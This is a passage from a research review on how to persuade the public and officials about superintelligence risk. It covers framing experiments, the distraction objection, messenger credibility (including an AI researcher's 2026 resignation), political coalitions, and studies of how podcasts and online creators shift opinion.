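A story about the reader's own life might work better still. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances, generates ways an event could affect them, and suggests sentences while they write the story themselves. Neither of their two experiments was about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 people, participants spent about six minutes writing about a specialist appointment delayed by cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, some used the system to write about a cyberattack on satellites.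 Other participants read a story by an expert, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Both risks felt closer to participants who wrote about their own lives than to those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Personal writing also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. It raised support for science funding by only 0.16, and the gain over unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from chance. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer, so the groups differed in topic as well as personalisation.

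Few people have settled political views about superintelligence, so in that respect it is more like satellite security than science funding. In both experiments, people who knew little about the subject tended to change their views more. That is a reason to try the method on AI risk, but two small experiments on superintelligence had discouraging results. In one, 39 Americans considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. In the other, 40 imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough. Neither exercise significantly changed support for international cooperation, though with so few people only a large effect would have shown up.

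### The distraction objection

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about large risks, quotes the editorial as an example of critics wanting to push the subject aside. If warnings about extinction distract people from present risks, those who hear them should become less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses.

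In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) looked for this effect in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. The table shows how people who saw the catastrophic-risk headlines differed from the control group.

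| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 (unclear) |
| How serious present harms would be | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| How likely present harms are | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |

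"Unclear" results could easily be due to chance after correction for the many comparisons the researchers made. Only the drop of 0.42 points fits the objection. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the third and largest experiment, which included the same question, found no drop. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that welcomed the study, overstates the opposite case when it says that warnings about extinction clearly seem to increase concern about present harms, since only the first experiment supports that.

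People answering a questionnaire can also rate every danger highly, but institutions have to choose because foundations have fixed budgets and legislatures have limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. The review cites other researchers who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

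The evidence on institutions is thinner, but most of it goes against the objection. Swoboda and colleagues broke the objection into steps, asking whether politics had shifted towards future dangers, whether warnings about extinction had caused any shift, and whether a shift would take anything away from present problems. They found the argument as a whole largely unsupported. Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology and had himself made the distraction argument, has publicly withdrawn it. The blog post quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His judgement carries some weight because he has no stake in defending talk of extinction. Still, it is a judgement, and nobody can say how much funders would have spent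 on present harms if the extinction debate had never happened.

A commenter on the same post raised the opposite possibility, that talking about present harms could make people less concerned about extinction. Campaigns that plan to start with jobs and children need to know whether this is true, but Hoes and Gilardi's published results don't settle it.

### Starting from present harms or saying it plainly

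Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with harms people already recognise, then turn the public pressure into broad rules. A government that requires safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection because of harm to teenagers could later apply the same rules to more dangerous systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the precedent of Molly Russell, a British girl. After she died, her father drew attention to what Instagram had shown her, and public pressure helped produce the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the kind of content she saw.

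This doesn't always happen, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. A law to protect children from chatbots could easily not address superintelligence at all.

Nate Soares argues for speaking openly about the danger in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Soares belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He thinks listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who treat the danger as shameful to mention teach others to dismiss it. At one dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests dared to say was that AI might help Iran build nuclear weapons. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps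 starting within three years.

Soares also thinks that mild proposals make a grave warning less believable. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less asked AI companies for annual safety reports. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the bill's drafters believes a still milder version might have become law. Soares thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary interference in a growing industry, because people who believed everyone was about to die would not ask for annual reports. He concedes that the outcome fits the drafter's explanation as well as his own.

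His main evidence is how people responded to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people they reached through distant personal connections also endorsed it. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

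Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. The endorsers agreed to read a book on the subject, which most people never do, and nobody gave a comparable group a milder one. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so publicly. This suggests a blunt message can convince a politician without producing any public action.

People who agree with Soares about speaking confidently may still question his manner. One critic argues that speakers shouldn't treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. Soares distinguishes plain content from an arrogant tone, and accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash.

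The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different audiences and aims in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between short slogans, while Soares describes officials and prominent people who had time for a whole book or a long conversation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes a similar distinction. It opposes the extinction message for mass campaigns but praises ControlAI, a small group that has used that message to win support from over a hundred British parliamentarians.

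Which arguments work also depends on the policy being proposed. The Engagious focus groups suggest that people will support testing and incident reports for everyday reasons. Unemployment and lonely teenagers are weaker reasons to ban superintelligence, because governments could address both without a ban. Anyone who wants a ban eventually has to argue that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The Engagious script does so openly, but only after discussing present problems and a real incident. That order looks like a sensible compromise for a general audience, although none of these tests compared it with a different one.

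### Fear and fatalism

Some communicators worry that frightening people will make them give up. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on terror management theory, which describes how people defend themselves against reminders of death. It predicts that many will dismiss a message such as "everyone dies" or cling more tightly to what they already believe. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this directly for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, however. They explain this by saying that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities, whereas no one has experienced an AI takeover.

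In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, participants read about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, while a control group read nothing about it. The fearful version raised people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful version produced the most support for regulation, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work. The fearful and hopeful versions both made people more willing to read about the subject and discuss it, which suggests that fear did not make them fatalistic.

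A pause and regulation may call for different emotions because a frightened person can easily see how stopping would help, but a speaker has to explain how regulation would make a dangerous technology safe. The Engagious groups included people who wanted action but doubted that the proposed regulation would work. Some liberals accepted the rules but expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

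Fatalism might also show up in what people do, not just in what they tell researchers. An experiment across several countries found that political messages about AI's economic effects shifted people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. The messages weren't about extinction, so the result isn't evidence specifically against frightening people. It is more of a problem for campaigners who expect talking about jobs to get people to protest.

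In The Argument's poll, few of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue. Hopelessness may be one reason, but distrust of both parties or a belief that the danger is distant could also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow frightened people for months and record whether they join campaigns, contact politicians or stop paying attention.

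## Which messengers people trust on AI

Whether a warning about superintelligence convinces people can depend on who gives it. The heads of AI companies, for example, did not sway conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. Source credibility, meaning how far listeners believe a speaker, depends on two separate judgements. Listeners judge the speaker's competence, or whether the speaker is in a position to know, and motive, or whether the speaker has a reason to hide or exaggerate the truth.

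### Competence and motive

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, a study of why people believe claims, reviews earlier experiments on credibility. In one, participants read an invented article about superfoods that seemed to come from the website of either a respected German newspaper or a tabloid. Those who saw the respected newspaper's name moved further towards the article's view. In a pooled analysis of many such experiments, a credible source had an effect of 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations straight after the message, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to above about 65% of it. The effect varied with people's prior knowledge, the strength of their attitudes and how long after the message researchers questioned them.

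Few people doubt that Sam Altman or Dario Amodei knows the technology, since the head of an AI company can see systems that nobody outside has used, but people do doubt their motives. A warning can advertise how powerful a product is, or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Even a warning that might cost the speaker money can look suspicious. According to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, President Trump questioned why industry leaders would want regulation and called efforts to rein in AI a "sick conspiracy".

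Academic scientists usually have less to gain than AI companies. In Anthropic's survey, nearly three times as many Americans trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies. Politicians rarely understand the technology, and they want votes. Clergy don't understand it either, but few people suspect them of trying to sell AI. A messenger's competence also depends on the claim. A priest can speak with some authority on whether a company may risk everyone's life without asking them, but not on whether an AI system will resist being switched off.

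### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A resigning employee knows the technology and gives something up to speak. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and code. He left on 8 September 2026. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, without calling it fake. He said researchers carry on despite the hazards because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

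Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic with no stake in the company, because he had been there for four months and employees must stay for six before they own their shares. That is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors and that his concern was about the future.

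The researcher who resigned from Anthropic could report first-hand how his colleagues talked. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI the right goals, publicly backed him the next day and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for giving superintelligence the right goals. Hubinger still worked there and was admitting a weakness in his own field, so it is hard to dismiss his statement as a grudge, but his estimate of the chance of extinction is still a personal judgement.

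Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November, a political scientist asked whether this damaged his credibility. Coxon replied "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he was unsure whether he had been right to leave Anthropic, and that he might return to an AI company. If governments act on his warning, OpenAI may be worth less, so he is arguing against his own financial interest. But listeners may also wonder how seriously he takes the danger if he is content to profit from it.

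Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang also has a financial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

Other researchers have resigned too, including Robert O'Callahan, who was working on faster AI chips at Google. Zvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that such departures are evidence against the claim that warnings are marketing. If a company wanted to spread fear, it would not discourage its staff from talking about extinction, and worried employees would not feel they had to quit before speaking. This is a good argument about employees' warnings but a weaker one about chief executives' warnings, because a company can promote carefully worded warnings and still discourage unscripted ones.

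Several resignations are also weaker evidence than their number suggests if the people who resigned influenced one another. According to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon, had been on the same British mathematics team.

### Whether citing expert agreement helps

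A communicator can also cite agreement among experts, as climate campaigners often do. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested such messages on 10,527 people. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group also read that scientists agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message.

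The basic message made people's estimates of scientific agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, but it strengthened their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference. The messages worked better on right-leaning people and on those who distrusted climate scientists, probably because they had underestimated the agreement more.

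*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some people read that either 97% or only 63% of climate scientists agreed, while others read about high or low agreement on the safety of genetically modified food. On both subjects, people's beliefs shifted with the amount of agreement they perceived.

Communicators on AI have no equivalent of the 97% figure. Eminent people signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, but a list of signatories doesn't show what share of a field agrees, and pioneers such as Yann LeCun reject the warning. Accurate figures might even make people less worried. Climate communicators mostly correct people who underestimate scientists' agreement, whereas the average participant in the AI Impacts survey already put the risk well above the experts' figure. Communicators could look for a narrower claim that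 most experts accept, such as that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligent system, but they would first need a survey showing that most experts do accept it.

### Religious and conservative speakers

Some speakers reach people who would not listen to an AI researcher. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, is about humanity in the age of AI. It lets a Catholic speaker raise the subject within the Church's own teaching rather than as a worry from Silicon Valley.

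Brendan and Randan Steinhauser, two Catholic Republican political organisers, are trying to do something similar among conservatives. Brendan helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and now heads the Alliance for Secure AI. Randan runs its coalition of religious believers. In an interview with the podcast host Liron Shapira, she argued that people who believe God made humans in his image have a moral duty to defend humanity. She had not followed the subject two years earlier, which may help her reach listeners who are new to it. The Steinhausers say Republicans are slowly being persuaded. Their work as organisers gives them good access to Republicans, but also a reason to be optimistic.

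Politicians can seem more competent on science by appearing with a scientist. In November 2025, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, at Georgetown University. According to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), Sanders said the struggle was over who controls AI and who benefits from it. That argument suits his supporters, who have heard him make it about other industries for years.

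On 15 September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Nearly 300 people attended. Other speakers and guests included religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Bannon told the audience "We're not doomers", rejecting a common nickname for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, though he asked for much of what they want.

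### Trump and the parties

The day before the assembly, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that calling the warnings a hoax put them in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and Trump's impeachments. A supporter who accepts that comparison can reject the warnings without examining them. Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. But on the same day he called the idea a hoax, Trump also said, "we have to be a little bit careful."

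Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that hostility to AI grew after these attacks began, citing a figure of 63% from a Politico poll. The poll can't show this because it ran from 13 to 15 September and Trump's posts appeared on the 14th, so many respondents may have answered before seeing them.

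Some advocates already fear that AI safety has become a Democratic cause. Shapira came out as a Republican because Democrats in Congress seemed to be using it to attack Trump. Brendan Steinhauser replied that the movement is still bipartisan, citing Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Josh Hawley, who has written a bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require that people be able to turn off any AI system, has supporters in both parties. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, accepts the need for guardrails but wants companies to police themselves because he fears that rules from Congress would let China win.

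So far, party leaders have divided over AI more clearly than their voters, and many voters in both parties fear that it could cause human extinction. If Republican voters follow Trump on AI, speakers like Hawley and Bannon will matter more, because a Republican can agree with them without siding with Democrats.

### The charge of a closed movement

Some critics object less to individual speakers than to the communities they come from. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about superintelligence almost as a religion, in which technology brings either salvation or doom. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks these communities discussed what superintelligence would do for so long that they began to take its arrival for granted. Ed Zitron, who writes about the AI industry's finances, sees talk of all-powerful machines as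 hype for products that lose money.

Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay by Ian Duncan, describes the rationalists, an internet community that is devoted to careful reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism. It reports that almost 500 people gathered in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025 for a ceremony about possible human extinction, and that many of them worked for organisations trying to build or restrain AI.

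People with strange customs and ceremonies can still be right about AI, and Duncan accepts that Coxon's warning may be sincere. He is more worried that the people who assess AI systems and the people who build them belong to the same circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances. If so, their agreement is weak evidence. Duncan wants compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside supervision, all of which would be useful whether or not the danger is real.

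Advocates can also cite people outside the movement whom the warning has convinced, such as Sanders. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer, so his support shows that their argument can persuade an outsider, but not that he reached the same conclusion independently.

Other critics allege coordination. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) considers Coxon sincere but describes him as a long-time believer who joined the industry and then chose his moment, with help from an organised network. The profile of Coxon supports only part of this. He knew rationalists in London before he worked in AI, but former colleagues did not consider him especially passionate about safety, and he stayed in pretraining after a friend urged him to leave it.

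The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* goes further and alleges a premeditated campaign for a slowdown. It traces donations, former jobs and shared funders among the groups involved. These links show that many of the advocates know and fund each other, as people in most political movements do, but not that anyone planned Coxon's resignation.

### Disclosing ties to effective altruism

Coxon's critics did find connections to publicize. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds work on AI risk. Three well-known advocates reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. When a television interviewer asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he said "Not at all." But he told the newspaper that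 profiled him that he had decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

Both answers can be true, since someone can take advice without running a joint campaign. Still, after the first answer, the second looked like a confession. Townhall admits that none of this disproves his claims, and it says he spent less than two months at Anthropic, half the time he gave Mills. If he had mentioned the scholarship and the advice at the start, his critics would have had much less to expose.

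There is good reason to say less about ties to effective altruism. A listener who has heard officials call the movement dangerous may stop listening when it is mentioned. It is easy to caricature because about 70% of its members lean left and most are male, white and highly educated, according to a 2024 survey. It isn't popular on the left either. A former Biden official told Politico that left-wingers in Washington "think EAs are the devil". Many ties are also slight, and someone who once attended a conference would mislead people by presenting that as an allegiance.

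A reasonable rule is to disclose money, shares, employment and help with publicity, and to answer honestly when anyone asks about the rest. The rule should also apply to people who dismiss the warnings, including executives who profit from fast development. Disclosure won't remove all suspicion. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that outsiders struggle to trust the movement's stated motives because its actions often lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking would. Outsiders can't tell which motive is real from a funder's name, so independent checks matter more than disclosure.

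### What coalitions cost

Speakers from outside the movement bring their own reasons and demands. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and knowledge, and to expel Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) treats this difference as a sign of the coalition's limits. The two demands are hard to combine because a treaty needs Chinese cooperation. Conservatives who share Sanders's fears may not want the laws he wants. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, an advocate of limited government agrees with him about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies, but is reluctant to call for new regulation.

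Partners can also bring bad arguments, which may weaken the good ones. Bannon often tells reporters that data centres are draining the country's aquifers. Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, by a co-founder of an AI company, puts data centres' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2%. *The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments, on subjects such as railway construction and health checks, in which a strong argument became less persuasive when researchers added a clearly weak one, apparently because people averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. A speaker who warns about both water and extinction may therefore do worse than one who warns only about extinction. The effect may be smaller when different members of a coalition make the two arguments.

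A partner's language can also do damage. The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the remark.

The commentator Anton Leicht thinks such costs are too high. He sees expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation as the movement's main assets, and fears that a badly run popular campaign would ruin both. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate anyway and that organised groups will shape the result. Who is right probably depends on the policy. Sanders and Bannon could both support safety tests, but their disagreement about China would keep them from both supporting a treaty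 with Beijing.

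## How podcasts and online creators change opinions

Podcasters and online creators have an audience before they mention politics. Joe Rogan, host of the most popular podcast in the United States, talks for hours with comedians, fighters and scientists and occasionally brings up politics. Research from the past two years suggests that hosts like him can shift opinions and perhaps votes, but the effects are small or uncertain. None of these studies was about superintelligence.

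### From entertainment to persuasion

The usual explanation of creators' influence has four steps. People first come for entertainment, such as comedy, sport or cooking. After many episodes they form a parasocial relationship, the one-sided feeling of knowing a host or creator personally. When the host then brings up a political subject, the audience resists it less than they would a campaign advert, because the remark seems to come from someone they know. Finally, the host keeps returning to the subject, which renews the effect before it wears off.

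Good evidence supports the first step. *The Joe Rogan Effect* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 466,328 overlapping segments of Rogan's transcripts and found that about 8% had a political slant, compared with about half of the segments on nine cable news programmes. Politics and entertainment appeared together in 43% of episodes of Rogan's show and 21 other online talk shows, compared with 17% of cable episodes.

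Evidence for the second step is weaker. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that creators were most persuasive among followers who trusted them and felt connected to them. But researchers can't randomly assign these feelings, and people who warm to a creator may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

The findings on the third step conflict. Participants in the same study rated creators who seldom discussed politics as more informative and trustworthy than other creators. But Chmel and colleagues also cite a study of Instagram influencers who suddenly turned political after the war between Israel and Hamas started, which found that their loyal followers then disengaged. People who follow a creator for recipes may tolerate an occasional remark about drug prices but leave when politics becomes the main subject.

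The fourth step is the least tested, because no one has yet varied how often listeners hear a message and then tracked them after they stopped hearing it.

### Who watches and listens

In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Chmel and colleagues, 37% of Americans aged 18 to 29 and 26% of those aged 30 to 49 regularly got news from social media creators. Trump's interview with Rogan drew more than 50 million views on YouTube before that year's election.

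Luth Research, a market research company, records what its panel members play on YouTube and Spotify, whereas surveys rely on people remembering what they watched. Ash and colleagues used its records from January 2023 to October 2025. Rogan came first among news and political creators, with 28,522 hours of viewing and listening, ahead of the liberal channel MeidasTouch with 20,184. Men accounted for 83% of Rogan's hours. Among people aged 19 to 28, his total was almost five times that of Fox News.

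These figures also show limits to Rogan's influence on young people. People aged 19 to 28 accounted for only 17% of his hours, and the median age of his audience was 35. Young people who played any of his content averaged 2.2 hours, which is less than one typical episode. Some may have been in the panel for only part of the period, but a few devoted fans probably account for much of the total. Many of the young people in Rogan's audience therefore seem to hear too little of him to form the kind of relationship the theory describes.

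### Paying people to follow creators

The best evidence that creators change opinions comes from the experiment by Chmel and colleagues. In August 2024 they recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. They randomly assigned some to follow five new creators until late December. An algorithm chose the creators to match each person's interests. All participants took surveys at the start, just before the November election and in January.

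One group of participants followed progressive commentators who mostly covered politics. Another followed mostly apolitical creators, who usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or history. These creators had fellowships from the Better Internet Initiative, which paid them to make about ten videos a year on climate change, democracy, the economy or health. The videos leaned liberal but didn't support a party. A third group, the placebo, followed creators who avoided politics altogether, so that the researchers could separate the effect of political content from the effect of using social media more. A fourth group received the initiative's messages as texts and emails every two weeks, and a control group received nothing.

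Recommending creators had little effect on what people watched, so the researchers paid a random subset of participants to watch closely. Every two weeks, these participants could earn $20 by answering at least four of five questions about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes themselves would not teach participants about it. Participants who took the quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 videos from each creator over the whole period. The YouTube histories that some of them shared suggest they watched 6 to 8 per creator on that platform.

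The table shows the results for people who were offered the quizzes. Positive numbers mean more knowledge, more liberal views or more participation. "Unclear" marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Mostly apolitical creators, compared with control | Mostly political creators, compared with control | Mostly apolitical creators, compared with placebo | Mostly political creators, compared with placebo |
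|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about political news, before the election (percentage points) | +10 | +19 | +5 | +14 |
| Policy views, before the election (standard deviations) | +0.05 (unclear) | +0.03 (unclear) | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Policy views, January (standard deviations) | +0.03 (unclear) | +0.05 (unclear) | −0.01 (unclear) | 0.00 (unclear) |
| Donations to liberal causes, January (standard deviations) | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
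| Political participation, January (standard deviations) | −0.02 (unclear) | −0.01 (unclear) | −0.10 (unclear) | −0.09 (unclear) |

The clearest effects on attitudes were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Chmel and colleagues point out that these are larger than the effects of most campaign outreach.

The effect on policy views depends heavily on the comparison group, though. Followers of progressive creators hardly changed their views compared with people who received nothing. The effect appears only in comparison with the placebo group, which had moved to the right. The researchers suspect that more time on social media during the campaign exposed the young, liberal-leaning participants to content more conservative than their own views, and that progressive creators offset this. That is plausible, but the evidence for the rightward shift is weak, and the shift was gone by January.

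The researchers asked each participant how to divide $100 among up to two of ten charities, and carried out 50 randomly selected choices. In the control group, 61% of people chose at least one liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of political ones. The gains in knowledge and donations held up best after the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons. But the researchers provided the money, so the donation result doesn't show that anyone would have given their own.

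Followers of political creators were also about six points more likely than the placebo group to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Chmel and colleagues are cautious about this figure because they found no similar effect on votes for the House or Senate.

### Why apolitical creators seemed more efficient

The mostly apolitical creators affected policy views and donations about as much as the political creators did, even though only about 20% of their videos touched on politics, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Chmel and colleagues conclude that the apolitical creators persuaded more per political video, probably because followers trusted them more. They suggest that campaigns could get more for their money by working with mostly apolitical creators.

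Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. If the first few political videos have most of the effect and the next hundred add little, any creator who makes many of them will have a smaller average effect per video. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask both kinds of creator to make the same number of political videos.

The text and email group received similar messages without a creator, so it also tests whether the messenger matters. Those messages raised liberal donations by a little under 0.1 standard deviations. The mostly apolitical creators raised them by 0.13 standard deviations more than the messages did, while the political creators' advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The apolitical creators' advantage may not come from a parasocial relationship, because the researchers paid people to study the creators' videos but not to read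 the emails.

### No effect on participation or priorities

The researchers found no increase in voter registration, turnout, protest or other political activity, and they checked turnout against official records where participants allowed it. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 0.1 standard deviations. Turnout in 2024 was unusually high, which left fewer people to mobilise. That may help explain the result for voting, but it hardly explains why protest and other activities didn't increase.

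The creators also did not change which issues people considered most important. This finding matters for communicators who hope podcasts will make AI a priority for voters, because many Americans already worry about AI but few rank it among their top issues.

### From one-minute videos to three-hour podcasts

The experiment provides little direct evidence about podcasts. The median video lasted between 53 and 88 seconds, depending on the kind of creator. Participants could ask about creators who made longer programmes, but only 39% did, and those who did watched very little of these programmes.

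Long episodes might persuade more because they give a host time to explain an argument and listeners time to grow attached to the host, but they might persuade less per hour if people half-listen while driving or cooking. Chmel and colleagues expect their results to understate creators' influence, since people probably feel closer to a creator they chose than to one researchers paid them to watch. But the paid viewers also had a quiz to prepare for, which may have made them watch more closely, and ordinary followers may already agree with much of what they hear, which leaves less room to change their opinions.

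Two of the five authors help run the Better Internet Initiative, which has an interest in a favourable result. These two contributed to the design and interpretation but could not access the data, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance, which are both good safeguards. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long experiment by other researchers that found no change in college students' attitudes.

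### Joe Rogan and cage fighting

Self-selection complicates studies of real podcast listeners, because young men who listen to Rogan may differ politically from those who don't, whatever he says. Ash and colleagues therefore used Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) events, which raise some people's exposure to him for reasons unrelated to politics. The UFC stages mixed martial arts fights in different American cities, and Rogan is its best-known commentator. When it holds an event in a city, local people become more interested in him.

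The effect shows up in two sets of data. In the quarter of a UFC event, the host area rose by about 6 places in the national ranking of Google searches for Rogan. In Luth's records, the daily chance that a young man in the host county played some Rogan content rose by almost half a percentage point over the next 150 days, relative to other groups. That increase is large compared with the average for the whole panel, which was 0.5% to 0.8% a day.

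The researchers then used voter records from primary elections, in which American parties choose their candidates, to see whether each primary voter voted in the Republican or the Democratic contest. They estimated the effect of a UFC event in the previous two years with a method called difference-in-differences. The simplest version subtracts the change in places without an event from the change in places with one. This removes national trends, but the UFC may choose cities that are changing politically for other reasons, such as an economic boom. So Ash and colleagues also compared young men with young women and with older people, who listen to Rogan less or have more settled politics.

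Here is the calculation with invented numbers, which stand for changes in the Republican share of primary voters, in percentage points.

| Group | Counties with a UFC event | Other counties | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | +6 | +2 | +4 |
| Young women | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Older men | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Older women | +2 | +1 | +1 |

Young men gained 3 points more than young women (4 minus 1), while older men gained 1 point more than older women (2 minus 1). The estimated effect on young men is therefore 2 points (3 minus 1). This is right only if, without the event, the gap between young men and young women in host counties would have changed by the same amount as the gap between older men and older women.

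### Why the average effect was zero

Across all elections since 2000, UFC events had no clear effect on young men. The estimated effect of −0.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But Rogan's politics changed during that time. According to the transcripts, he favoured Bernie Sanders around the 2016 and 2020 elections and used mostly left-wing populist language. From 2021 his language became mostly right-wing populist, and he grew more favourable to Trump.

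Ash and colleagues found opposite effects in different elections, which offset each other in the overall average. In the 2016 and 2020 presidential primaries, UFC events lowered young men's Republican share by about 1.5 points relative to the other groups. In 2024, they raised it by about 2.5 points.

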